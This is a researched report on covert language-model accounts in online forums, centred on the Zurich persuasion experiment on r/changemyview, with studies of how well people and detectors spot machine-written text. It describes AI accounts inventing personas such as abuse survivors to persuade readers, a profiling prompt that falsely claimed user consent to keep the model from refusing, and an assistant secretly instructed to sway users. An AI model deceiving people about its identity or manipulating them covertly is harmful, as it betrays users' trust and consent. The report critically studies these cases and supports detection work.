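Neither version of the page required testers to tell readers that a machine had written a text, though the page did refer to separate usage guidelines, which may have been stricter. OpenAI's later *Sharing & publication policy* requires users to review each output by hand before they share it, put their own name or their company's on it, and disclose that it is AI-generated in a way no reader could reasonably miss. Porr would have broken the last two requirements, and thegentlemetre all three. Under the same policy, people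 should not present a text as wholly the work of an AI if a human helped to write it. Business Insider did roughly that when it told readers that artificial intelligence had "generated entirely" an article whose headline and introduction Porr had written.

An early form of the policy existed by about the end of 2021, when the lawyer Justin MacFayden discussed it in Law Insider's *OpenAI's Terms of Service*. The policy treated occasional and frequent posting separately, and referred frequent posters to a review before launch. OpenAI described it as slightly more permissive than earlier rules, so stricter ones must have existed, but it is unclear whether they were in force in the summer of 2020. MacFayden thought that OpenAI could act on public posts if its staff saw them, but could hardly police what people showed to small private groups. Thegentlemetre's comments were public, but they were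 connected with GPT-3 only because of the account's unusual speed and a leftover label.

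## What have deliberate covert experiments on online communities found?

University of Zurich researchers ran the best-known covert experiment on an online community between November 2024 and March 2025, posting comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit devoted to debate. The comments persuaded some people, or at least earned their thanks. They appeared to change minds several times as often as human commenters did, but the comparison has too many flaws to show whether they had an advantage or how large it was.

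The Zurich team registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned posts to different kinds of comment, and compared the results with a human success rate. Porr and the operator of thegentlemetre had done none of these things in their earlier experiments.

### A government consultation and a 4chan board

In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested a US government website that collects public comments on proposed policies. His program submitted 1,001 comments, all written by a language model, about a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. The program stopped once these made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. Weiss disclosed and withdrew them, then published *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* that December. People he asked to sort a sample into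 human and machine-written comments did no better than chance. But nobody on the website could question the supposed commenters, so the test was easier to pass than it would have been on a forum.

Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, ran his experiment on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where people answer each other. He announced it on Reddit in 2022, as ykilcher, in *This is the worst AI ever*. He had trained an open model called GPT-J further on more than three years of the board's posts and built bots that posted its output there. People who tried the model reported that even the prompt "hi" could produce a rant about immigrants. The board shows a flag for the country each post seems to come from, and users became suspicious of a very active poster with the flag of the Seychelles. Kilcher's video has a chapter on how they identified it as a bot. One commenter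 on the announcement mentions nine other bots.

Kilcher had no comparison group and did not measure how many users the bots fooled. Another commenter remembered a much older chat bot that convinced dozens of people it was a person. It picked out a rare word in someone's message, searched a log for an old message with the same word, and repeated that message. Fooling some people for a while is therefore not a demanding test of a language model, and the Zurich researchers tried to measure something harder.

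### How the Zurich team produced a comment

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion they are willing to reconsider, and others argue against it. Every direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta, which other users can see. The forum had about 3.8 million members.

The team described its method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A language model with access to web search screened each new post and rejected it if a good answer required knowledge from after December 2023, when the training data of one of the models ended. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of the poster. In the "community aligned"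 condition, the reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

For the profile, another model read up to 100 of the person's latest posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt. It lists clues such as regional slang, mentions of college or retirement, and the other parts of Reddit that the person visits, and it allows "unknown" as an answer. It also includes the claim that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". None of the users had given informed consent, which means agreeing to take part in a study after being told what it involves. The researchers probably included the claim to stop the model from refusing the task.

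The software next generated sixteen candidate replies, and a language model chose one by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed each chosen comment before it was posted. The software waited a random time before posting, typically about 15 minutes and never less than 10. This delay removed a clue that had drawn attention to thegentlemetre, which wrote long answers within a minute.

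In the tournament, a machine chose among sixteen candidate replies, much as Araoz chose among up to nine drafts. If one reply in ten were outstanding and the judge always recognised it, the tournament would pick an outstanding reply about 81 percent of the time. Few people write sixteen versions of a Reddit comment. The experiment therefore tested the whole process of generating and selecting replies rather than a model's first attempt.

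### The invented identities

In many of the comments, the accounts posed as people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described what had happened to him at 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, one account argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

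*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a planned prompt found by the researcher Raphael Wimmer. It ruled out "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". These instructions are hard to reconcile, since a made-up story about surviving abuse is a lie about what the reader takes to be a real event.

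Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such claims were in 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 42.9 percent of them, the supposed author claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience. 46.1 percent referred to the identity of a group or of the person being answered, and 67.2 percent did at least one of the two. Only 3.9 percent claimed formal credentials, while 64.7 percent appealed to personal experience in some way.

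Another language model applied these labels. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, so the figures are probably about right. The 42.9 percent share includes trivial claims, such as working in the technology industry, so it does not measure how many comments described trauma. The released comments are not labelled by condition, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the models invented identities more often when they had a profile of the reader.

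The human reviewer did not remove these stories, although the review's stated purpose was to keep harmful or unethical content off the forum. According to The Decoder, one of the accounts argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers later maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a press article copied in the AI Incident Database.

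### How many people changed their minds

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, by The Decoder's count, a success rate of about 7.7 percent. The draft's figures are much higher because the researchers left out every post that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced the number of posts they had commented on from 1,061 to 478.

Among those 478, the personalised comments received a delta 18.0 percent of the time, the generic ones 16.8 percent, and the community-aligned ones 9.0 percent. The human rate was 2.7 percent. The researchers concluded that their comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

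The profiles made little difference, if any. If each condition had a third of the posts, the gap between the personalised and generic comments is about two deltas. The 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of rates reasonably compatible with the data, are 13 to 25 percent for the personalised comments and 12 to 23 percent for the generic ones, so they overlap almost completely. The Decoder's heading that personalised AI had "the highest persuasive power" is true of the averages, but the experiment is not good evidence that guessing people's age and politics helped.

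### What the deleted posts do to the rate

The researchers excluded 583 deleted posts, or 55 percent of the total. This could bias the results, because the posts were deleted after the comments had gone up. Users who were annoyed by the replies, or had stopped reading them, may have been more likely to delete their posts than users who had thanked a commenter for a good argument. If so, excluding deleted posts removed more failures than successes.

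Excluding the deleted posts could have a large effect on the success rate. If the three conditions were the same size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. If none of the deleted posts produced any, the success rate across all 1,061 posts would be less than half as high.

| Calculation | Success rate | Multiple of the 2.7% human rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 deltas on 478 surviving posts | 14.6% | 5.4 |
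| The same deltas on all 1,061 posts | 6.6% | 2.4 |
| 137 deltas on 1,783 comments | 7.7% | 2.8 |

The second row is probably too harsh. The accounts won 137 deltas in total, and some of the roughly 67 missing from the draft's results may well have been on posts that were later deleted. The problem with the third row is that the 1,783 comments may include follow-up replies in the same discussion, or comments that hardly anyone could see. Reddit hid many of the team's early accounts from other users, and a hidden comment can't win a delta. The released archive covers 33 accounts, so it evidently includes some of the hidden ones.

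The public totals are hard to reconcile. Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,515 discussion threads in the archive, far more than the 1,061 posts in the draft. Yet the archive has fewer comments than The Decoder reports. The hidden accounts might explain some of the gap. The draft also describes the experiment as still running, so its count may not be final. Nobody can determine which denominator is right without the team's own data.

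The researchers also don't say whether they removed deleted posts from the human figures. If they did, the ratio of the machine rate to the human rate could still be roughly correct, even though both rates are too high. Otherwise, they compared machine comments on surviving posts with human comments on all posts.

### How the human rate was built

To calculate the human rate, the researchers took people's direct replies to posts and counted a reply as successful if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the discussion below it. This favours the human commenters, because they get credit for arguments that they or someone else made later, though other features of the comparison favour the language models.

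The most serious problem may be that the software and the humans spread their comments across posts differently. The team's software commented on posts one by one, so a quiet post counted as much as a busy one. The human rate pools all direct replies, so busy posts dominate it. In a made-up example, two people each post an opinion and award one delta, the first after receiving 5 replies and the second after receiving 95. The pooled success rate is 2 in 100, or 2 percent. A commenter of exactly average ability who wrote one of the replies to each post would have a one-in-five chance of the first delta and a one-in-95 chance of the second, which averages 10.5 percent. That is about five times the community's rate, even though the commenter is no more persuasive than average.

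Real posts may differ less in popularity than those two, and nobody outside the team can calculate how much of the gap this accounts for. The researchers report that their results held up after they adjusted for how soon each comment followed the post, and were similar across topics and readability levels. They do not mention adjusting for the number of competing replies.

The human comments were also an odd standard of quality. The pooled rate gives a hasty one-line objection as much weight as a careful argument, whereas each machine comment had been chosen from sixteen candidates, and half of those in the archive were longer than 226 words. The researchers also made a comparison with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than about 99 percent of these users, and than 98 percent of "experts",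 who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that. This comparison excludes careless one-off commenters, but regulars who prefer busy posts would still be at a disadvantage.

Another difference is that the models could invent a biography. Willison points out that the result might only show that debaters who make up personal stories do better than those who stick to the truth, whether or not they are machines. Some human users surely lie too, but the prompt explicitly allowed the models to do so every time. The team could have tested this by including a condition that banned invented personas, but it didn't. The released text alone can't answer the question either, because the archive does not show which comments won deltas in which condition.

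Later evidence makes the direction of the Zurich result more believable. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in almost 19,000 conversations and found the models reliably more persuasive. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match a model limited to human writing speed and length. The study used newer models in live conversations, so while it makes it plausible that the Zurich models were better than the average commenter on r/changemyview, it can't establish whether they were two or six times as good.

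### What a delta measures

A delta shows that a poster was willing to say publicly that a comment had affected their view, though the change can be small. In an example in the researchers' draft, someone argues that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. The poster gives one delta with thanks for pointing out factors they had ignored, and another after agreeing that all teachers should be paid well. The poster does not clearly say in either reply that their original opinion was wrong.

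Some posters may also award deltas out of politeness, or because the forum expects them to be open-minded, and nobody asked them a week later what they believed. The same doubts apply to deltas for human comments, so they matter less for the comparison between models and humans than for the broader claim that the models changed people's opinions.

The posters were unusual too, because they had asked strangers to argue with them. They did not know they were arguing with a machine, but they knew every direct reply was an attempt to change their mind. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about propaganda that reaches people who have not asked for an argument.

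The team also could not be sure that every poster was a person. Jaidka and Ahmed mention that community members raised this objection after the disclosure. A delta awarded by a bot would not be evidence that a person was persuaded, and if other bots were commenting, the "human" rate included them too. Thirteen of the team's own accounts stayed active for months, so bots run by other people could have done the same. Their number is unknown, but a handful would not have changed the results much.

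### Did anyone notice?

The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", and inferred that networks of accounts posting such comments could blend into online communities. But users who suspect a machine may say nothing, and the researchers didn't ask them afterward which comments had seemed suspicious. They also didn't report how they searched the replies for doubts.

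The comments contained clues that readers could have noticed. Willison quotes one by an account called markusruscht, in which both of his wife's parents emigrated from El Salvador, but a few lines later her mother was born just inside the US border. The wife, her parents and the border crossing were all invented. A reader might have taken the contradiction for carelessness.

Reddit had meanwhile detected many of the accounts. In a statement quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers said they had launched 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else without notifying its owner. The remaining 13 accounts posted a total of about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000, or roughly one comment in 500, so most regular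 users would rarely have seen one.

A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public. This is compatible with the company's statement that it had not known about the study, because its systems can flag an account as inauthentic without revealing who is behind it. The systems may have flagged the accounts because of how they were created or used, rather than because of the text they posted. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts were caught early, so the claim that nobody raised concerns applies mainly to the rest.

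### What happened after the experiment

In April 2024, long before posting its first comment, the team asked the university's ethics committee to review four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. One of them would use language models in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The draft mentions only that the committee approved the study. A second Retraction Watch article, published after *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, reported that the researchers had not followed the recommendations.

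The team contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting its data. It apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking it. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They exchanged messages with the researchers for more than a month and filed a complaint with the university, objecting among other things that the team had added user profiling without a new ethics review.

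The university replied that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. It called the risks to users minimal and the findings important, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate and beyond the committee's power. Whether researchers may run such an experiment at all is a separate question from whether these researchers followed the advice they received.

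On 26 April the moderators told the community about the experiment in a post that drew about 1,500 comments. The post listed the accounts and some of the identities they had claimed. The moderators did not name the researchers. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without having to post anything to its users.

Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. By the end of the month, the researchers had decided not to publish. The university promised an inquiry and a stricter review process, in which researchers would coordinate with online communities before experimenting on them. The researchers later offered the community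 a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

As far as is publicly known, neither Reddit's demands nor the university's inquiry has led to any further result. Because of the decision not to publish, the team's only account of its results is still a draft a few pages long, and outsiders can't check the calculations behind it. The main addition in 2026 was Jaidka and Ahmed's study of the comments. They found that nearly all the comments contradicted or corrected the other person at some point and that three-quarters cited outside sources, a larger share than earlier studies had found in human comments on the forum. They did not compare the machine-written comments with human ones in the same discussions, so the topics may account for part of the difference.

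### Field experiments since Zurich

In the month when the Zurich experiment became public, Oda, Makovi and colleagues began a smaller intervention on Reddit, reported in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026). They gave awards to users in 12 general-interest sections from two accounts, one that looked like an ordinary person's and one openly presented as a bot. Each award came with a short fixed message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the post had won a lottery. The researchers used a language model to help avoid sensitive posts, but not to write the messages.

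Across 2,442 posts and comments, the awards did not make people write more. Recipients were more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human than to the bot, so they had noticed who the award was from. People who won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing, but that result could be due to chance, because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for them. The experiment shows that an account which seems human can get more replies than a labelled bot, even when their messages are otherwise the same.

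*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested hidden persuasion over a longer period, though with a chatbot and not on a forum. The team recruited 3,160 people to use an assistant it had built. For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew they were talking to a machine and were in a study, but not that the assistant had these instructions.

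After eight weeks, the participants' views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with people from another group shifted views about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. The secret instructions had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more mentions of basic income, only about 3.4 percent of the conversations mentioned it, and 40 percent of the participants never encountered it. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

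The comparison helps to explain why the Zurich comments could have done well. Posters on r/changemyview had asked for arguments against their views, and the comments argued openly, concealing only that a machine wrote them. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people knew they were using a machine but not that it was trying to persuade them, and most had come to talk about something else. A forum account that slipped opinions into unrelated discussions might have similarly few chances to persuade, although no one has tested this on a forum.

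Velez and colleagues also asked participants whether the assistant had seemed to be trying to persuade them. People whose assistant had secret instructions gave ratings about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than people whose assistant had none. They were also slightly less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend, although they had not used it measurably less during the eight weeks. The researchers found this suspicion only because they asked both groups, and would have missed it if they had just counted complaints or messages.

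## Can people tell that a forum member is a language model?

Most people can't reliably identify a language model by reading a few of its posts, and a short conversation with it often doesn't help. Some people who regularly use language models for their own writing are very good at recognising machine-written articles, but the tests that showed this did not include forum posts.

Most experiments report how often the judges were right, which means little without knowing how often guessing would be right. A judge who tosses a coin for each text will be right about half the time, however many of the texts are machine-written. But if 85 percent of the texts are machine-written, a judge who always answers "machine" will be right 85 percent of the time, and one who always answers "human" will be right 15 percent of the time.

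### Short texts and misleading cues

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people through Amazon's crowdworking site. Each person read five stories, news articles or recipes, cut off soon after 100 words, and rated how likely each was to be machine-written. People who saw a mixture of human and GPT-2 texts were right 57.9 percent of the time. With GPT-3 the figure was 49.9 percent, no better than chance. Readers in the GPT-3 groups tended to assume that a person had written the text, and about two-thirds of their answers were "human".

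When people explained their judgments, they mentioned spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as content. They also contradicted each other. For example, a spelling mistake could convince one reader that a person had written the text and another that a machine had. Practising on three example texts raised accuracy to only 55 percent. Much like a moderator looking at a stranger's first post, these readers had no history to check and could not ask questions.

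Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, investigated why people are so bad at recognizing AI-generated text. They showed 4,600 participants self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the main experiments, participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written them 50 to 52 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent. Neither a cash incentive nor immediate feedback noticeably changed their accuracy.

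The participants agreed with each other more often than random guesses would, which suggests they relied on the same misleading cues. They suspected profiles with long words and unusual word pairs, although people had written most of those. They trusted profiles that used the first person or mentioned family, but these features were equally common in human-written and generated profiles. Other crowdworkers marked which profiles were nonsensical or repetitive. A rule based on their answers identified the source 58.8 percent of the time, so the profiles contained some useful clues.

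Jakesch and colleagues then used software to select machine-written profiles with the features that people trust. Participants judged 65.7 percent of these to be human, but only 51.7 percent of the profiles that people had written. If someone running a language model selects its texts this way, a moderator who screens new members by their introductions could turn away more people than machines.

### When people and bots shared a server

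In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) used a setting much closer to a real online community. They set up their own server for Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter, and had 36 people discuss politics there with 30 accounts run by GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The experiment had three rounds of four days each, according to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*. The participants knew that some of the accounts were bots, but not how many. When asked after each round which accounts were bots, they were right only 42 percent of the time.

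One possible reason the human participants did worse than a coin toss is that they were playing roles too. The researchers had given them personas written in the same way as the bots' prompts, and a person acting out an assigned character may well seem artificial. The bots' personas affected people's judgements much more than the choice of model did. Two of the least detected personas were women described as organised and capable of strategic thinking. The experiment shows that four days of conversation may not be enough to expose a bot, but it is weaker evidence about forums where people write as themselves and have known each other for years.

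In a follow-up study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues showed threads from the server to 1,095 people who had not taken part. Each person saw two threads with five replies each and clicked on the replies they thought bots had written. Like the original participants, they were right 42 percent of the time.

This second 42 percent may be low mostly because readers suspected too few replies. Bots had written 85 percent of the replies on the server. If the excerpts had the same mix, someone who clicked on four replies in ten at random would be right about 43 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6). The number of perfect scores is better evidence that people were guessing. Only 54 people judged all five replies correctly in one of their two threads, and two did so in both. If everyone had tossed a coin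 for each reply, about 66 people would be expected to do so in one thread and one person in both.

### Questioning the suspect

Forum members who doubt an account can ask it questions. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested how much this helps. Each judge chatted with a person and a language model at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Random guessing would pick the model half the time. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) recounts that judges took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73 percent of its trials when a prompt told it to play a particular kind of person. They took GPT-4o, which had no such persona, for the person in 21 percent, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s.

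The models differed as well as the prompts, but Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) note in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* that Jones and Bergen found large gains from the persona itself. Moderators should therefore not assume that an undisclosed model will sound like the chatbot they use at work. Di Maio and colleagues also put 17 people and 19 models into anonymous three-minute chats in groups of four. People sometimes mistook the models for humans, but the experiment was too small to measure reliably how often this happens.

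Giving judges more time may not be enough either. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected the model to struggle because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Each of 36 judges put about five questions to both a person and the model, then compared the answers. Seventeen judges correctly identified the model, 16 were wrong, and three were too unsure to count. With so few judges, the true success rate among those who decided could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

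Colloquial language misled the judges most. One judge took the model for a person because its answer lacked a comma and contained the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". Judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about personal experiences or tested the known limits of language models. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Members of a specialist forum could ask about such things, though newer models may answer more convincingly.

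Most forum members only read what others write. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, had 109 students read conversations from an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen and judge whether the one answering questions was a person or a machine. The students were right 48.6 percent of the time, while the original questioners had been right 64.8 percent of the time about the same conversations. The students judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human in 78 percent of cases, and the real people in only 58 percent.

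The questioners were volunteers recruited through social media, so the gap may not come entirely from the difference between asking and reading. Still, the students' task was much like that of a moderator who reads a thread after a complaint, so a member who talked to the account may be a better judge than the moderator.

### Reddit threads and newer models

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a Reddit post with two sets of comments side by side, one real and one generated by a language model to match the real set's length and structure. Participants picked the real comments 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were right 66 percent of the time when GPT-4o had written the generated comments and 56 percent when Llama 3 had.

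The most successful participants often said that the machine-written comments lacked sarcasm or humour, or were too formal. These cues probably worked because the researchers had asked the models to behave like Reddit users without giving them personas. In Finland, ChatGPT had written its own prompt for passing as a person, and informal language misled the judges.

A moderator rarely has a genuine version of the same thread for comparison. According to signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, someone who is right 61 percent of the time with a pair would be right about 58 percent with a single thread. Longer threads did not consistently improve accuracy, which was highest with eight comments and close to guessing with sixteen, perhaps because people lost concentration.

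In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used 3,824 human judges to compare two generations of models. The judges saw pairs of short answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges who had to pick out the machine's answer had a *d′* score, which is zero for guessing, of 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. Judges who had to pick out the human's answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5.

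When shown one human answer and one from GPT-5, people did clearly better when asked to pick the machine's answer than when asked to pick the human's, even though the two tasks are logically the same. The wording of a moderator's question may therefore matter. Frequent chatbot users were better than others at picking GPT-5's answer, but no better at picking the human's.

A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 percent accuracy. People had relied heavily on length to spot GPT-4, which wrote longer answers than humans did. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length. Its denser punctuation and lack of typing errors were stronger clues, but people made only modest use of them. All the answers responded to the same set of stories, so a moderator can't expect the same clues to work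 as well on a forum.

### Why some people are much better

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) obtained much better results in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They used 300 articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half generated from the same titles. In the first batch of 60, four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 57 percent of the machine-written articles and 52 percent of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used them for writing flagged 93 percent of the machine-written articles and under 5 percent of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

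The five experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns and quotations in which everyone sounded the same. But one expert failed to detect most of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and all of those it wrote with instructions to seem human. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, much as the Finnish judges did. The other four outvoted this expert, but a moderator working alone has no one to correct such mistakes.

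Practice probably explains much of the difference between these experts and the judges in other studies, but seeing machine-written text does not seem to be enough. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites research by Chein and colleagues in which people who had seen more mixed human and machine content online were no better at telling the two apart. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told after each answer whether they were right got better at recognizing GPT-4o's writing and at knowing when they were unsure.

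Feedback did not help participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, probably because the models had been customised to write profiles and may have had few distinctive habits for participants to learn. GPT-4o tends to write like a polite assistant unless its prompt says otherwise. An article can also show many more of a model's habits than a short profile or comment can.

Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and they think reading everything by hand is impractical for moderating a forum. They paid each reader two dollars per article. At that rate, having five experts check the roughly 7,000 comments that r/changemyview receives each day would cost $70,000 a day. Comments are quicker to read, but even a tenth of that would be far too much for volunteer moderators. Checking 50 posts from one disputed account would cost about $500, so a panel might be worthwhile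 in an important case.

### One post or months of posts

A moderator who is slightly better than chance at judging single posts might still do well with an account's whole history. Suppose the moderator judges each post separately and then adopts whichever verdict was more common. The table shows how often that final verdict would be correct if mistakes on different posts were unrelated.

| Correct on a single post | Correct after 25 posts | Correct after 101 posts |
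|---|---|---|
| 58% | 79% | 95% |
| 52% | 58% | 66% |
| 45% | 31% | 16% |

The bottom row describes a moderator who relies on a misleading cue, such as slang, and becomes more certain of the wrong answer with every post. The top row is too optimistic, because mistakes about posts from one account are usually related. If a prompt tells the model to write casually, all its posts will look casual. A long history does offer other evidence, such as contradictions in the member's life story, posting times, and other records that software can examine.

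The longest of these experiments lasted four days per round, so none of them tested how well people judge an account they have known for months. Some of the Zurich team's accounts were active for months, but the team never asked the forum's members about them.

If a long-standing member lets a language model take over their account, people who know the member well might be more likely to notice. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one member of their own team, using ten years of the person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the real person and the imitation at once, and 13 identified the person correctly. Guessing would be expected to produce ten correct answers, but with so few people the difference could easily be luck. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a study in which imitations of one person's messages fooled strangers much more often than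 acquaintances.

An account that a language model has run from the start is harder to detect by a change in style, because it has no earlier human posts for comparison. Members who have read its posts for a year may know its habits well and think of them as the writer's personality.

### Readers who have not been warned

The judges in all these experiments knew that some of the text might be machine-written, a warning that forum readers usually don't get. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and say what they thought of the sender. They told one group that the sender had written it, a second that AI had, and a third only that AI might have been involved. They told a fourth group nothing about AI.

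Readers who allow for the chance that AI wrote a message should rate its sender somewhere between the ratings given by readers who know who or what wrote it. Suppose, for illustration, that readers rate a sender 6 out of 7 when they know the person wrote the email and 4 when they know AI did. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should give a 5. But the participants who were told nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as if they knew a person had written the message. Unfamiliarity with such tools doesn't explain this, since 46 percent of the whole sample had used one to write messages in the previous two weeks.

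The emails were hypothetical, and Zhu and Molnar measured impressions of the sender, not detection. But their result suggests that ordinary readers would catch fewer machines than the judges in the other experiments, and wrongly accuse fewer people. So a moderator can't conclude from a lack of complaints that everyone on the forum is human.

Some readers become suspicious without prompting, though not always with good reason. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined 36 online reviews in which customers accused books of being AI-generated. Two of the reviews accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. In a few other cases, several reviewers accused the same book, and some of them pointed to evidence such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. Moderators can investigate that kind of evidence much more easily than a complaint about bland prose. For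 example, the app's name in the middle of a comment helped to expose thegentlemetre.

When someone complains that a forum member is a language model, their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the four people whose accuracy was close to chance rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. According to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), most of the forum users surveyed believed they could recognise machine-written content, but users who were interviewed often struggled to do so.

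Moderators who mistake a person for a language model may drive away someone who was looking for company. *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* quotes the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, who describes spammers using language models to write applications for accounts on Mastodon servers. He sees no reliable way to refuse these applications without also rejecting real people, and says that each such mistake "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

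## Can software or account records tell?

Software can recognise long, unedited texts written by a language model fairly well, but it is much worse at recognising the short comments that make up most forum discussions. Account records can show that accounts are automated or controlled by the same person or group. They reveal little about a person who pastes a model's answers into an ordinary account by hand.

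### Scoring how predictable a text is

A detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. One kind uses its own language model to measure how predictable each word is. Language models favour probable words, so their texts tend to be more predictable than human ones.

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. In the earlier example, where "rise" had a probability of 60 percent, "fall" 30 percent and "crash" 10 percent, the surprisals in base 2 are 0.7, 1.7 and 3.3. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) used GPT-2 to score 200 essays by people and 200 by GPT-4 Turbo. The human essays had higher surprisal on average, and it varied more from word to word. Basani and Chen's detector therefore also measures how surprisal rises and falls through a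 text.

Some passages are hard to predict no matter who writes them. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that several research teams have used on Reddit, allows for this. It adds up the log probabilities of the actual words and subtracts the total it would expect if the scoring model had drawn each word at random from its own probabilities. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of that total. For the single word in the example, "rise" would score 0.7, "fall" −0.5 and "crash" −2.5. A high score over a whole text means the writer kept choosing likely words, which suggests a machine, though a person who relies on stock phrases can also score high.

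### Training a classifier on examples

Developers can also train a program to tell human and machine-written texts apart, using examples whose origin they know. In *SOGPTSpotter*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier for the programming site Stack Overflow, which bans answers by ChatGPT. To check a suspect answer, the classifier has GPT-4 Turbo answer the same question and measures how closely the suspect answer resembles this reference. It was trained on thousands of questions, each with a human answer from before ChatGPT and a generated one. Training taught it to score the generated answers as more similar to the reference than the human ones.

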